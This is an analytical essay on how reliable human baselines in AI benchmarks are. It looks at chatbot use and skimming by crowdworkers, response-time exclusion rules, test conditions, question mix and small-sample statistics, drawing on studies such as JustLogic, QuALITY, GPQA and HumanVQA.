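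Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as translation, but some answers were obviously machine-written. In the main study, the researchers blocked copying and pasting and added other protections, and only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

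All these numbers come from writing tasks, where chatbots are most obviously useful. A multiple-choice question takes one click, so participants have less typing to avoid. But a hard deduction takes a lot of thinking, and *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports that people use models particularly on open-ended or difficult items. The rate of AI use among people answering reasoning benchmarks could therefore be well below a third or above it. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) describes a trial with about 3,000 Prolific participants that runs until the end of December 2026. The trial records both AI use and performance, so it may help narrow down this rate.

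Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to using a language model. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to make participants exert real effort, with 20 attempts per task. On average, the models got 100% on adding three numbers, 94% on decoding letters and 90% on completing number sequences, but only 27% on counting zeros in a table and 25% on small sudokus. At a hypothetical 25 cents per correct answer, every model would have earned far more than it cost to run, and the best would have made a profit of $3.92 out of a possible $5 per task.

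The sudoku result looks like a safe harbour for researchers, but I wouldn't rely on it.

The best model solved 85% of the sudokus, even though the researchers counted any response longer than 2,048 tokens (word fragments) as wrong, which may have penalised models that reason at length. A participant who used the best model for each task would have averaged 93%. These results show that using a model would be worthwhile for participants, but not how many do so.

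Some people worry about programs that complete whole studies without a human. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reports building one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a survey is much easier than keeping up a credible account on a platform that monitors its users. Their distinction is fair, although one of them works for Prolific, another has advised it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

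Two preprints have tried to count such programs, with different results. *AI Agent Prevalence* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged 11% to 16% of those on MTurk and at most 1% of those elsewhere. The flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than of language models. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objection that outsiders can't check the tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests catch every program and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, about 4% of respondents on the platform with the lowest failure rate were programs.

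Ordinary participants with a chatbot open in another tab are probably the bigger problem for a human baseline. They have real accounts and histories, and they pass any check for whether a human is present.

### Low scores without shortcuts

Many crowdworkers are careful. At least 98% of the Prolific participants in Douglas and colleagues' survey passed each of the five attention checks. The psychologist Justin Sulik estimates in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform. He partly blames researchers who pay too little for long, boring tasks, and says that even people who are trying hard have lapses of attention.

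Failed checks can also mislead. Douglas and colleagues describe a check that asked people to respond to the statement "All my friends are aliens". One participant replied that we are all aliens if there is other life out there, which was the wrong answer even though the participant had clearly read the statement.

Limited English is another cause. When the psychologist Leib Litman and colleagues showed pictures to MTurk workers with a history of poor data, 96% of the workers used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. In video interviews, the team found real people, many of whom spoke little English. A worker who speaks little English could try hard on a JustLogic paragraph, with its university-level sentences about feedlot cattle, and still do badly.

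Careful participants can also lose points by misunderstanding the instructions or questions. One may take "uncertain" to mean "I'm not sure", when it means that the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. Another may read "if" as "only if", as people often do in conversation. If a parent says "if you finish your dinner, you can have dessert", the child reasonably infers that there is no dessert otherwise. In a logic test that inference is an error, and a person who makes it consistently will lose points on many questions even if they read every word.

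## What can time on task reveal?

A participant who skims and one who reads carefully but takes "if" to mean "only if" can give the same wrong answer, but the careful one probably takes longer. Researchers can easily record time on task, the time a participant spends on a question or a part of it, when the test runs in a browser. The only firm inference it supports is that someone who answers faster than a person can read the text did not deduce the answer from the whole text.

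A quick scan can be enough to answer "uncertain" correctly on JustLogic, so a fast answer isn't necessarily a guess. But a "true" or "false" answer normally depends on all the premises, so a participant who gives one too quickly to have read them all must have used a shortcut or been lucky.

### How fast can people read?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, paid 400 Prolific participants to read pairs of scientific abstracts and say which they preferred. To find people who weren't reading, they took a rough minimum reading time from earlier research:

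minimum reading time = 225 ms + 25 ms × number of characters

They discarded any rating that took less than 40% of this minimum. The cut-off is deliberately lenient because some people skim or decide partway through.

For 1,500 characters, roughly the length of one pair of abstracts, the minimum is 37.7 seconds and the cut-off is 15.1 seconds. At six characters per word, including the space, finishing in the minimum time means reading about 400 words a minute, which is faster than most adults read. Finishing at the cut-off means reading about 1,000 words a minute, and hardly anyone could follow an argument at that speed.

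If a JustLogic premise averages 100 characters, which is a rough guess, the two or three premises at proof size one take at least 5 to 8 seconds to read, and the 8 to 15 at size seven take at least 20 to 38 seconds. Cut-offs at 40% of those times would be 2 to 3 seconds and 8 to 15 seconds. A full set of seven questions, with 35 to 63 premises, would take at least 89 to 159 seconds to read. If the suspiciously short times that Chen and colleagues mentioned were under a minute and a half for the whole set, those participants can't have read everything. But the imaginary participant in the previous section who skims seven questions in three minutes would pass even if the cut-off were the full reading time.

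Juzek and Ward first excluded 11 people for completing too few items and 158 for failing attention checks, which were items with an instruction in the middle of the text to click the left button. They then removed everyone who fell below the cut-off on five or more items. This speed rule removed 18 of the remaining 231 people, or about 8%. Attention checks alone would have missed these 18, although many of the people who failed the checks would also have failed the speed rule.

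Participants who went too fast got a warning, which probably reduced how many did so. The warning may have made some of them read and others just wait before clicking.

The participants were giving preferences, which have no right answers, so nobody can check whether the fast ones did worse. Educational researchers can check this with their tests, which have answer keys.

### Response-time effort

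Students who take a test that doesn't affect their grades sometimes click through it without trying. Educational researchers use the term "rapid guess" for an answer given too quickly to reflect real work. In 2005 Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed response-time effort, a score of each test-taker's effort based on such answers.

The researcher sets a time threshold for each question. An answer counts as 1 if it took at least that long and 0 if it was faster, and the test-taker's score is the average:

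response-time effort = answers at or above the threshold ÷ number of questions

Someone who answers 18 of 20 questions at a plausible speed scores 0.9. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026) follows a common convention of treating people as engaged only if they score above 0.9. That cutoff would be harsh on a test as short as JustLogic's, where one fast answer out of seven lowers the score to 0.86.

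The measure is also limited to multiple-choice questions that people must answer before they can move on, as Wise and Gao (2017) note in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*. If people can return to a question, they may spend little time on one visit because they did the work on another.

#### Where should the threshold be?

The simplest threshold is the same number of seconds for every question. Welling and colleagues tried five seconds. A fixed threshold needs no data, but it doesn't account for how much there is to read.

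Another method, the normative threshold, flags answers given in less than a set percentage of the average time people take on the question, usually 10%, with a maximum threshold of ten seconds. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* uses it because it is cautious, missing some rapid guesses but being less likely to flag honest work. Other researchers go up to 15% or 20%. People who stop working partway through a question can raise the average, so *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* first caps extremely long times at two standard deviations above the mean.

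A more laborious method is to plot everyone's times for a question and look for two humps, a small one for guessers and a larger one for people who worked on it. The threshold goes at the lowest point between them. Observers can disagree about where that is, and some questions have only one hump. Welling and colleagues warn that this method tends to set the threshold too high, which flags honest answers as guesses.

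The table compares these rules with the reading-time rule on two invented questions. The short one has 300 characters and takes people 30 seconds on average, while the long one has 1,500 characters and takes 90 seconds.

| Rule | Short question | Long question |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 5 s | 5 s |
| 10% of average time | 3 s | 9 s |
| 20% of average time, at most 10 s | 6 s | 10 s |
| 40% of minimum reading time | 3 s | 15 s |
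| Full minimum reading time | 8 s | 38 s |

The rules differ most on the long question. Someone who reads at the maximum speed for ten seconds covers about 390 characters, a quarter of the text, and still passes all three thresholds from educational testing. Those thresholds can detect people who barely looked at a question, but not people who skim a long paragraph.

#### Are fast answers really guesses?

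If the fast answers are blind guesses, their accuracy should be close to chance. Welling and colleagues looked at 478 current and former university students in Germany who took a reading test online without supervision. On 14 questions with four options each, the fixed threshold flagged 2.8% of answers, and thresholds chosen by eye flagged 3.3%. The students got 32.0% and 34.1% of the flagged answers right, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

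That is close enough to chance to show that most of the flagged answers were guesses. The excess over chance probably isn't luck, though, because it is based on roughly 170 to 200 answers. If guesses are right 25% of the time and genuine quick answers 75% of the time, 14% to 18% of the flagged answers were genuine. Some students may instead have looked just long enough to rule out an implausible option.

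The test also shows that effort can fade. The fixed threshold flagged 0.2% of answers to the first question and 4.9% of answers to the last.

Other tests have no clear boundary between guessing and working. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks* describes a search for thresholds on 11 questions, using both time and accuracy. Only two questions had one, and one person fell below it on the first and eight on the second. On most of the other nine, people who answered very quickly were right fairly often.

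On JustLogic, participants could answer quickly and far more accurately than chance without reasoning. Someone who matches words can score about 72%, and their fast answers would look like those of a quick thinker. Because this shortcut works so well, accuracy above chance is weak evidence of deduction, though accuracy near chance is still good evidence of guessing.

Simulations can make the thresholds look better than they are, for a similar reason. In one by Welling and colleagues, the thresholds correctly classified over 98% of genuine answers. The fixed threshold caught at least 72% of the rapid guesses, and thresholds set separately for each question caught at least 89%. But the simulation included no skimmers. Its participants either guessed, typically in about 3.5 seconds, or worked on the question for an average of 15 to 40 seconds.

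### What can people answer after a skim?

A more direct approach is to make people skim and see how well they do. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) did this for *QuALITY*, a benchmark of four-option questions about long articles. They wanted questions that people couldn't answer by skimming or searching for keywords, so they tested every question under time pressure, a procedure they called speed validation.

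Five MTurk workers tried each question. They read the question and its options with no time limit, then pressed a button to reveal the article. They had 40 seconds to skim it or search for words before it disappeared, then five more seconds to answer. They earned a bonus of 20 cents per correct answer as an incentive to try. One question in ten was a check with an easily found answer, such as who said a particular line. The workers got 83.8% of these right, so most of them were making an effort.

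The articles averaged close to 4,000 words, which would take about ten minutes to read even at Juzek and Ward's minimum reading time. In 40 seconds, a reader at that speed would cover about 7% of an article. The workers still got 48.2% of the real questions right. When workers from the same pool had unlimited time, 91.2% of their individual answers matched the official ones.

The skimmers didn't find all of those answers in the articles. Some options are more plausible than others, and the best model that saw only the questions and options scored 43.3%, although it had trained on similar questions. The workers improved from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues suggest that they developed better search strategies, but removing some inaccurate workers along the way may also have raised the score.

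A question went into the benchmark's hard half if most of the five skimmers got it wrong, so skimmers scored at most 40% on each hard question. When three new workers with unlimited time voted on each answer, the majority was right on 97.0% of the easier questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

Workers judged that a question needed at least a third of the article 26.1% of the time in the hard half and 21.7% of the time in the easier half. These ratings don't really support the idea that hard questions require reading the whole article. Many may instead depend on a paragraph that is difficult to find in 40 seconds. Whether a question is labelled hard also depends on how practised the skimmers were, since they might have got a question wrong in the first round but right in the last.

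Speed validation is still very useful for interpreting a human average, because it replaces an assumption with a measurement. The earlier calculation for JustLogic assumed that careless answers were blind guesses. If researchers instead measure the accuracy of skimmers, *k*, and of careful readers, *c*, and a share *s* of the answers in a new sample comes from skimming, then

average = *sk* + (1 − *s*)*c*

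Suppose a new group of participants averaged 80% on QuALITY's questions. With *k* at 48.2% and *c* at 91.2%, about 26% of their answers would have come from skimming. This assumes that the skimmers among them do as well as people skimming for a bonus. If lazy skimmers scored only 35%, the share would be 20%.

The method works best when skimmers and careful readers get very different scores. On JustLogic, matching words is so effective that the average score might give almost no information about how many people read the premises.

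### Timing the premises and the answer separately

Total time also doesn't show which part of a question someone skipped. Two people might each spend a minute on a JustLogic question. One reads the premises for 50 seconds and takes 10 to answer, while the other glances at them for 5 seconds and spends 55 choosing an answer. Both would pass every threshold in the table above.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, timed reading and choosing separately in a test of everyday reasoning. Participants saw a scenario with a gap, such as "Ali is facing Chicago. Ali turns right. Chicago is BLANK Ali." They pressed the space bar to reveal two options, here "left of" and "right of", and then pressed another key to choose. The time before they pressed the space bar counted as reading time, and the time after it as choice time.

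The scenario stayed on the screen when the options appeared, so a short reading time doesn't prove that a participant skipped it. They may have pressed the space bar straight away and read everything together. Hiding the scenario when the options appear would solve this problem and do little harm if the scenario is three short sentences, but with 15 premises about cattle and light bulbs, the task would test memory rather than logic.

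The order of presentation also affects how hard a long deduction is. Readers who see the statement first know what to look for. Without it, someone with 15 premises can only derive whatever seems useful, or wait. Models usually get the premises and the statement in one prompt, so a test that withholds the statement from people gives them a harder task, and their score is no longer a fair baseline. QuALITY avoids this by showing the question before the text, and it still times the text separately.

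Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for carelessness without using time. Their participants averaged only 71%, which could have meant many were guessing, so the researchers gave a second group some questions twice. People who got a question wrong were more likely to get it wrong again, by an estimated factor of 3.84. Blind guessing wouldn't make errors repeat like this, but a habitual shortcut would, and the researchers argue that people solve such problems largely by matching patterns.

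### Should researchers exclude fast participants?

A person who answers quickly may be good at the task. Someone who has studied logic can recognise a disjunctive syllogism at a glance, while someone who hasn't may spend two minutes on it and get it wrong. A slow participant may be working hard, but may also be taking a break or waiting for a chatbot to answer. Excluding people by speed can therefore remove some of the best participants and keep some of the worst.

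The bigger danger is that researchers choose the rule after seeing the scores. Suppose ten people take a 20-question test on which a model scores 75%:

| Participant | Average time per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 s | 35% |
| B | 9 s | 45% |
| C | 14 s | 95% |
| D | 18 s | 90% |
| E | 25 s | 60% |
| F | 40 s | 75% |
| G | 60 s | 80% |
| H | 75 s | 85% |
| I | 90 s | 80% |
| J | 240 s | 55% |

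The human average is 70%, so the model is ahead. Excluding everyone who took less than 10 seconds per question removes A and B and raises the average to 77.5%, which puts people ahead. A 20-second limit also removes C and D, and the average falls to 72.5%, so the model is ahead again. If the researchers use the 10-second limit and also exclude J for being distracted, the human average rises to 80.7%.

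Each of these rules sounds reasonable, so a researcher can choose between them to get a preferred result without changing any answers. The 20-second limit supports reporting a superhuman model, while excluding A, B and J supports the claim that the benchmark is still hard for models. This can happen without bad faith, because people tend to look harder for problems in the data when the result surprises them.

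Choosing the rule in advance removes this freedom but doesn't guarantee an accurate average. Researchers must still decide whether to discard whole participants or only their fast answers. In simulations by Welling and colleagues, discarding only the fast answers was clearly better. In the worst case, rapid guessing made a gap of one standard deviation between two groups look about 0.15 standard deviations smaller. Adjusting for each person's overall effort barely reduced this error, while treating individual fast answers as missing reduced it to about 0.03.

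However, their statistical model accounts for the difficulty of each question, and the plain averages in most benchmark papers do not. People guess more often on hard questions, so discarding fast answers leaves too large a share of answers to easy questions. Suppose half the questions on a three-option test are easy and half are hard, and people who try get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. If participants instead guess on half the hard questions, their raw average is 66%. Discarding the guesses raises it to 77%, which is further from 70% than the raw average was.

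Averaging the easy and hard questions separately and then combining the two averages would bring the result back to 70%. This correction works only if people give up at random among the hard questions. If they give up on the ones they couldn't have solved, the corrected average is still too high.

### When time is the baseline

Some evaluations use the time people take as the reference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates software tasks by how long skilled people need to complete them, and estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. In such evaluations, participants who skim or guess distort the measured times as well as the accuracy.

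On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses lower the average time even when only correct attempts are timed. Timing only those attempts makes sense because a wrong answer doesn't show how long the task takes, but it removes only the unlucky guesses. Suppose 12 people each work on a three-option question for 90 seconds and 9 get it right, while 6 others guess after 5 seconds and 2 get it right. The average time for a correct answer is about 75 seconds, although everyone who worked through the question took 90.

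Lucky guesses are rare on open-ended tasks, but averaging only the successful attempts can make a task seem quicker than it is. Suppose ten people try a programming task. Four solve it, after 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, and six give up after an hour. The average successful attempt took 35 minutes, so the task counts as a 35-minute task, even though most of the group couldn't do it in 60. All ten together spent 500 minutes to produce four solutions, or 125 minutes per solution.

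The fast successes probably came from the most skilled people, so their average understates how long a typical member of the group would need. If the other six had carried on and each finished after two hours, the average would have been 86 minutes. The error tends to be larger on harder tasks, because fewer people solve them. Skimming usually makes a model look better, but this error can make it look worse, because a model that solves the task is credited with 35 minutes of human work instead of 86.

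## What does a human average measure?

Even if researchers could remove every skimmer, guesser and chatbot user from their data, the human average would still depend on who the remaining participants were, how they took the test and which questions they got. JustLogic's 73.0%, for example, is the mean for 18 MTurk workers on 42 questions. Other workers, instructions or questions could have produced a different mean, even if everyone had answered carefully.

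### Who took the test?

In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. MTurk workers scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%. For subjects based on real exams, they used the 95th-percentile test-taker's score where they could find it, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. For the rest, they made educated guesses. The expert estimate describes an imaginary panel of specialists who each answer only the questions in their own field, and nobody actually scored 89.8% on the test. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which was higher than the MTurk workers' score but less than half the expert estimate.

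David Rein and colleagues tested both kinds of people directly for GPQA (2023), a set of 448 hard four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the question's field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. GPT-4 scored 39%, again between the two groups.

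The MTurk workers on MMLU and the non-experts on GPQA have nearly the same average score, but the two averages mean different things. GPQA's non-experts clearly put in effort and the questions were still too hard for them, whereas nobody knows how hard the MTurk workers tried. Leading models have since passed the expert scores on both tests, so these comparisons are now mostly of historical interest.

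A current example is SimpleBench, which has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. Its reference group is people with high-school knowledge. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives a human baseline of 83.7%, while the best model tested, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%.

The human average comes from nine people. If one of them had scored 17 points lower, the average would have been 81.8%, and Claude Fable would have been ahead. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a modest spread, the 95% margin of error for nine people would be nearly 8 points. People may well be better at these questions, but a lead of 1.8 points is too small to establish that with so few participants.

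### Can people reread the text?

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, compared how well seven models and 400 people understand simple sentences. In one example, they were given "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and had to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. The correct answer is yes. As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 did best at 83%, and the next two, Llama 2 and Falcon, got 66%.

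The people averaged about 90%. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, suspected that this was so high because participants could look back at the text after reading the question. They gave the same questions to 120 people on Prolific. Half saw the text and the question on one page. The other half saw the question only after the text had gone. Here are their results beside the models' scores for one-word answers:

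| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People who could reread | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon | 76% |
| People who couldn't reread | 73.0% |

GPT-4 therefore scores below people in one condition and above them in the other. The published version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adds that two reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, got everything right, so the choice of condition no longer matters for them.

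#### Which condition is fair?

Rakshit and colleagues think the lower human figure is the better measure of comprehension. They argue that people normally take in language once, in order, and mostly reread when they haven't understood something. Someone who can scan back and forth is solving a puzzle by searching the text for the name in the question. They also point out that some models' predictions track human reading times in experiments where people see one word at a time and can't look back.

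The argument for the higher figure is that a model has the whole text available while it answers, as Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge. Dentella and colleagues also argue that distraction and limited working memory can make people misjudge a sentence at first, but that they can get it right on reflection. People have much less opportunity to reflect when the text is taken away.

Letting participants reread the text seems better for a reasoning benchmark, because hiding it makes the task partly a memory test, as it would with JustLogic's long premises. The lower figure, without rereading, would be a sensible reference for a claim about following speech, but then the model should also get the text only once, which isn't how these models work.

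Before the retest, Dentella's group took a related position in another dispute, about judgments of grammar. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued that researchers overestimate AI when they apply different standards to people and models. Both sides could use that principle here, since it supports letting people reread, as models can, and giving models the same benefit of the doubt as people when they answer oddly.

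#### What else moved the scores

The rereading condition should have reproduced the original 90%, but participants averaged 85.2%. Rakshit and colleagues note that the original average included two trivial check questions, such as whether a red door is red, while theirs did not. Those checks made up 5% of the trials, so if everyone got them right, leaving them out lowers the average only from 90% to 89.5%. The remaining difference of about four points must have another cause, perhaps different participants. That difference is about as large as the gap between GPT-4 and the people who could reread.

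Some human "errors" were also reasonable answers. In 40% of the questions, the action is one people usually do to each other, such as kissing, hugging or greeting. If Molly kissed Donna, was Molly kissed? The official answer is "no" because the text doesn't mention it, but many people assume Donna kissed her back. Dentella and colleagues recognised that some people would read such verbs this way. People made more errors on these questions in both studies, as did the weakest models, Bard and Gemini.

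Grading the models' longer answers was difficult too. Rakshit and colleagues had 350 people judge all 840 of them, and at least 80% of the judges disagreed with the original mark on 245. They accepted 191 answers that the first study had marked wrong and rejected 54 that it had marked right. Those corrections would raise the models' average on the longer answers by about 16 points, more than the effect of letting people reread.

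### How long can people look?

*HumanVQA*, released in November 2026, did a similar test with questions about images. It took 960 questions from ten existing benchmarks, cut each to two answer options, and varied how people saw them. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short for the eyes to move around it, or for as long as they chose. The question appeared either before the image or after it had gone.

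| Image | Question | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| No time limit | After the image | 75.8% |
| No time limit | Before the image | 81.0% |

These averages come from 100 people who took the main test online. Another 20 took it in a laboratory, and 33 took a version with more answer options.

Of the 20 models, 13 beat the lowest human average but only six beat the highest, so seven are above or below human level depending on the procedure. Nobody would normally collect a benchmark's baseline by flashing images for 80 milliseconds, so the full 14-point range exaggerates how much the procedure usually matters. But the two conditions without a time limit are both plausible ways to run a study, and they differ by 5.2 points just because one shows the question first.

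The number of answer options had a larger effect. The 33 people in the extra study answered 192 of the questions with their original two to five options, and accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower than with two. Most of that drop is lost luck. If someone knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, and a guess is right with probability *g*, then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

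People who saw the question first and had no time limit scored 73.6% with two options, where *g* is 50%, and 57.8% with the original options, where *g* is about 25%. Solving for *k* gives 47% and 44%, respectively. So people could see about as much of what they needed in one version as in the other, even though their average scores were 16 points apart.

Some published human scores are far higher than those in *HumanVQA*. V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, has a published human score of 98.95%, but *HumanVQA*'s participants got 60.6% at best. The two scores come from different samples of questions in different formats, though *HumanVQA*'s two-option format should have made the task easier. A likely reason for the gap is that *HumanVQA* showed images at most 6.7 inches wide and participants couldn't zoom in.

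That limit also affects the comparison with models. V\* and two other benchmarks supplied 30% of the questions but 76% of the cases where a strong model was right and most people were wrong. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% overall, and part of its lead over people is probably due to the size of the participants' screens.

Readers of most benchmark papers can't check for any of this. *HumanVQA* counted 49 human baselines in its audit, and the benchmark reports for 28 of them didn't give the number of participants. Only one report mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The human studies may have been careful, but the reports don't describe them in enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

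### When few people score near the average

Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, gave 126 people traditional Japanese children's riddles, which depend on puns, numbers that sound like words, or the parts of a written character. Each person tried 20 of the 120 riddles in an online survey. The mean score was 52.9%, but scores clustered at 0 and 20 out of 20.

If everyone had a 52.9% chance of solving each riddle, most people would have solved around 10 or 11. The standard deviation would have been about 11 percentage points, and about three people in a million would have had a perfect score. The 95% confidence interval for the mean, 46.6% to 59.2%, implies that the actual standard deviation was about 36 points.

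The researchers connect the two peaks with studies of insight, in which people are stuck until the answer suddenly comes to them. That explains why a person either gets a riddle or doesn't, but it explains less well why the same person would get all 20, or none, when the riddles varied in difficulty. Some people may know this kind of riddle very well. Participants could also have looked up the answers, which were on the same public website as the riddles, and anyone who gave up at the start would have scored zero. In the worst case, the 52.9% is partly an average of people who looked up the answers and people who didn't try.

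GPT-5 solved about half the riddles, which put its accuracy inside the confidence interval for the human mean. Models without extended reasoning averaged 7.6% and reasoning models 17.6%. Hardly any participants scored close to GPT-5, because one large group did far worse and another did far better, so its score doesn't show that it solves riddles like an average Japanese adult.

### The mix of questions

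Even without other problems, a human average depends on how many questions of each type are in the test. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs 30 riddles from the internet with altered versions written to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the only explanation needed is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

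The researchers tested nine models and 100 people. The people each answered six questions in person at Princeton University, with no time limit. They got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, mostly because they answered as if the altered riddles contained tricks.

Because the test had equal numbers of both types, the overall scores were nearly the same, at 65.8% for people and 67.9% for models. Other mixes would have given very different results:

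| Share of real riddles | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.5% | 50.7% |
| 25% | 73.0% | 59.3% |
| 50% | 65.5% | 67.8% |
| 75% | 58.0% | 76.4% |
| 100% | 50.5% | 84.9% |

People and models would tie if 46% of the riddles were real. There is no correct proportion of real riddles, so the question of who is better at this test overall has no answer. JustLogic has a milder form of this problem, since more long proofs could have put people ahead of DeepSeek R1. Averages on the ARC puzzles, covered later, also depend on which puzzles people get.

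The marking rule also had a large effect on the human average, though most readers of a benchmark table would never hear about it. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the standard answer to each riddle, and by that rule people answered 36.7% of the real ones correctly. They then found that some riddles had other logical solutions, and accepting those raised the human score to 50.5%.

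### Percentiles

A benchmark can report a model's percentile among human participants instead of comparing the model with their average. A model at the 80th percentile scores higher than 80% of the people in the reference group. Percentiles would show the odd distribution of human scores on the Japanese riddles, where a model that improved from 30% to 70% would overtake very few people.

A percentile still depends on the choice of group. A model that scored 50% on GPQA would rank high among the non-experts and low among the experts. Estimating percentiles also takes many more participants than estimating an average, because researchers are usually interested in the top of the range, where there are few people. To tell the 95th percentile from the 99th directly, a researcher would need hundreds of participants.

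*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) tested five computer science undergraduates at University College London. It adapted a detective board game in which players read a case, visit locations to collect clues, and answer questions such as how the victim died. The cases aren't available online, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The students answered 37 questions across 11 cases, updating their answers after every location, and each answer earned 0 to 3 points. The overall score combines the score for the final answers with the average score over the whole case, so it rewards solving a case early.

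The students scored 0.89, 1.29, 1.55, 1.61 and 1.80, with a mean of 1.43. GPT-4.1 scored 1.45 and GPT-5 scored 2.10. Leelawat and Griffin put these models at the 53rd and 98th percentiles of human performance. By their estimates, models rose from the lower quartile of the human group to about the top 5% over nine months of 2025. They attribute about half of the improvement to steady progress and half to the arrival of reasoning models.

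The direct evidence for GPT-5's rank is that it beat all five students. This isn't very unusual, since a sixth student picked at random from the same population would also beat the other five one time in six. The researchers arrived at a 98th percentile by assuming that human scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and using the five scores to estimate its centre and width.

Five scores are too few to estimate the spread reliably. The usual correction for estimating both the mean and the spread from so small a sample puts GPT-5 at about the 92nd percentile, still assuming a bell curve. Leelawat and Griffin also calculated 95% intervals by resampling people, questions and model runs. These run from the 86th to the 100th percentile for GPT-5, and from 0 to the 91st for GPT-4.1, which is so wide that we learn almost nothing about where GPT-4.1 stands. Scores also don't have to follow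 a bell curve, as the Japanese riddles show.

The models' progress is much better established than their rank. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 1.10 on the same cases where GPT-5 scored 2.10. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.17 from repeated runs and the limited number of questions, so the improvement is real regardless of how the five students scored. Leelawat and Griffin also call the top 5% "expert" level, which is a stretch because it refers to the top of an estimated distribution of students, none of whom was an expert detective.

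### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Someone who knows how to multiply may still get 7 × 8 wrong when tired. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that a gap between people and machines can come from limits unrelated to the ability being tested, and that a fair comparison should put similar limits on both.

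Errors by unmotivated people are weak evidence of what people can't do. GPQA's experts had the knowledge to answer some of the questions they got wrong. They scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards.

Effort may also have affected the detective scores. Leelawat and Griffin paid their players by the hour, so the players had no reason to rush, and doubled the pay of whoever scored highest on each case. They later wondered whether the bonus had discouraged players who thought they couldn't win. Players who took longer did better. Spending 75 minutes on each case instead of 50 was associated with a score about 0.60 higher. Adding that to the human mean gives 2.03, close to GPT-5's 2.10. With only five players, we can't tell whether the extra time raised the scores or the better detectives just enjoyed spending longer on the cases.

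Sometimes how people actually perform matters more than how well they could perform. If a company wants to know whether a model can replace the crowdworkers who label its data, it should compare the model with those workers under their usual conditions, including when they are bored. An average from people who weren't trying very hard is then a fair baseline.

People can also use the distinction to excuse any bad result by saying that participants would have done better if they had tried. That claim needs evidence that people do better under better conditions. The retest of Dentella's questions provides some, because people who could reread scored 12 points higher than those who couldn't. Nobody has published a comparable test for JustLogic.

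#### Do models get the same allowance?

Researchers often excuse errors in people that they count against models. Dentella and colleagues attributed human errors to factors such as distraction and limited memory, but wrote that the systematic errors of models have no similarly straightforward explanation. Their examples included seven sentences that linguists classify as grammatical or ungrammatical, most of which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had misjudged. Goldberg and colleagues then asked their 120 participants to rate the same sentences from 1 to 7. The participants disagreed with the linguists on five or six of the seven, depending on the cutoff for counting a sentence as grammatical. For instance, they found "More people have been to Russia than I have" fairly acceptable, though it doesn't make sense on a close reading. If such errors are lapses when people make them, they can't by themselves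 show that models lack understanding.

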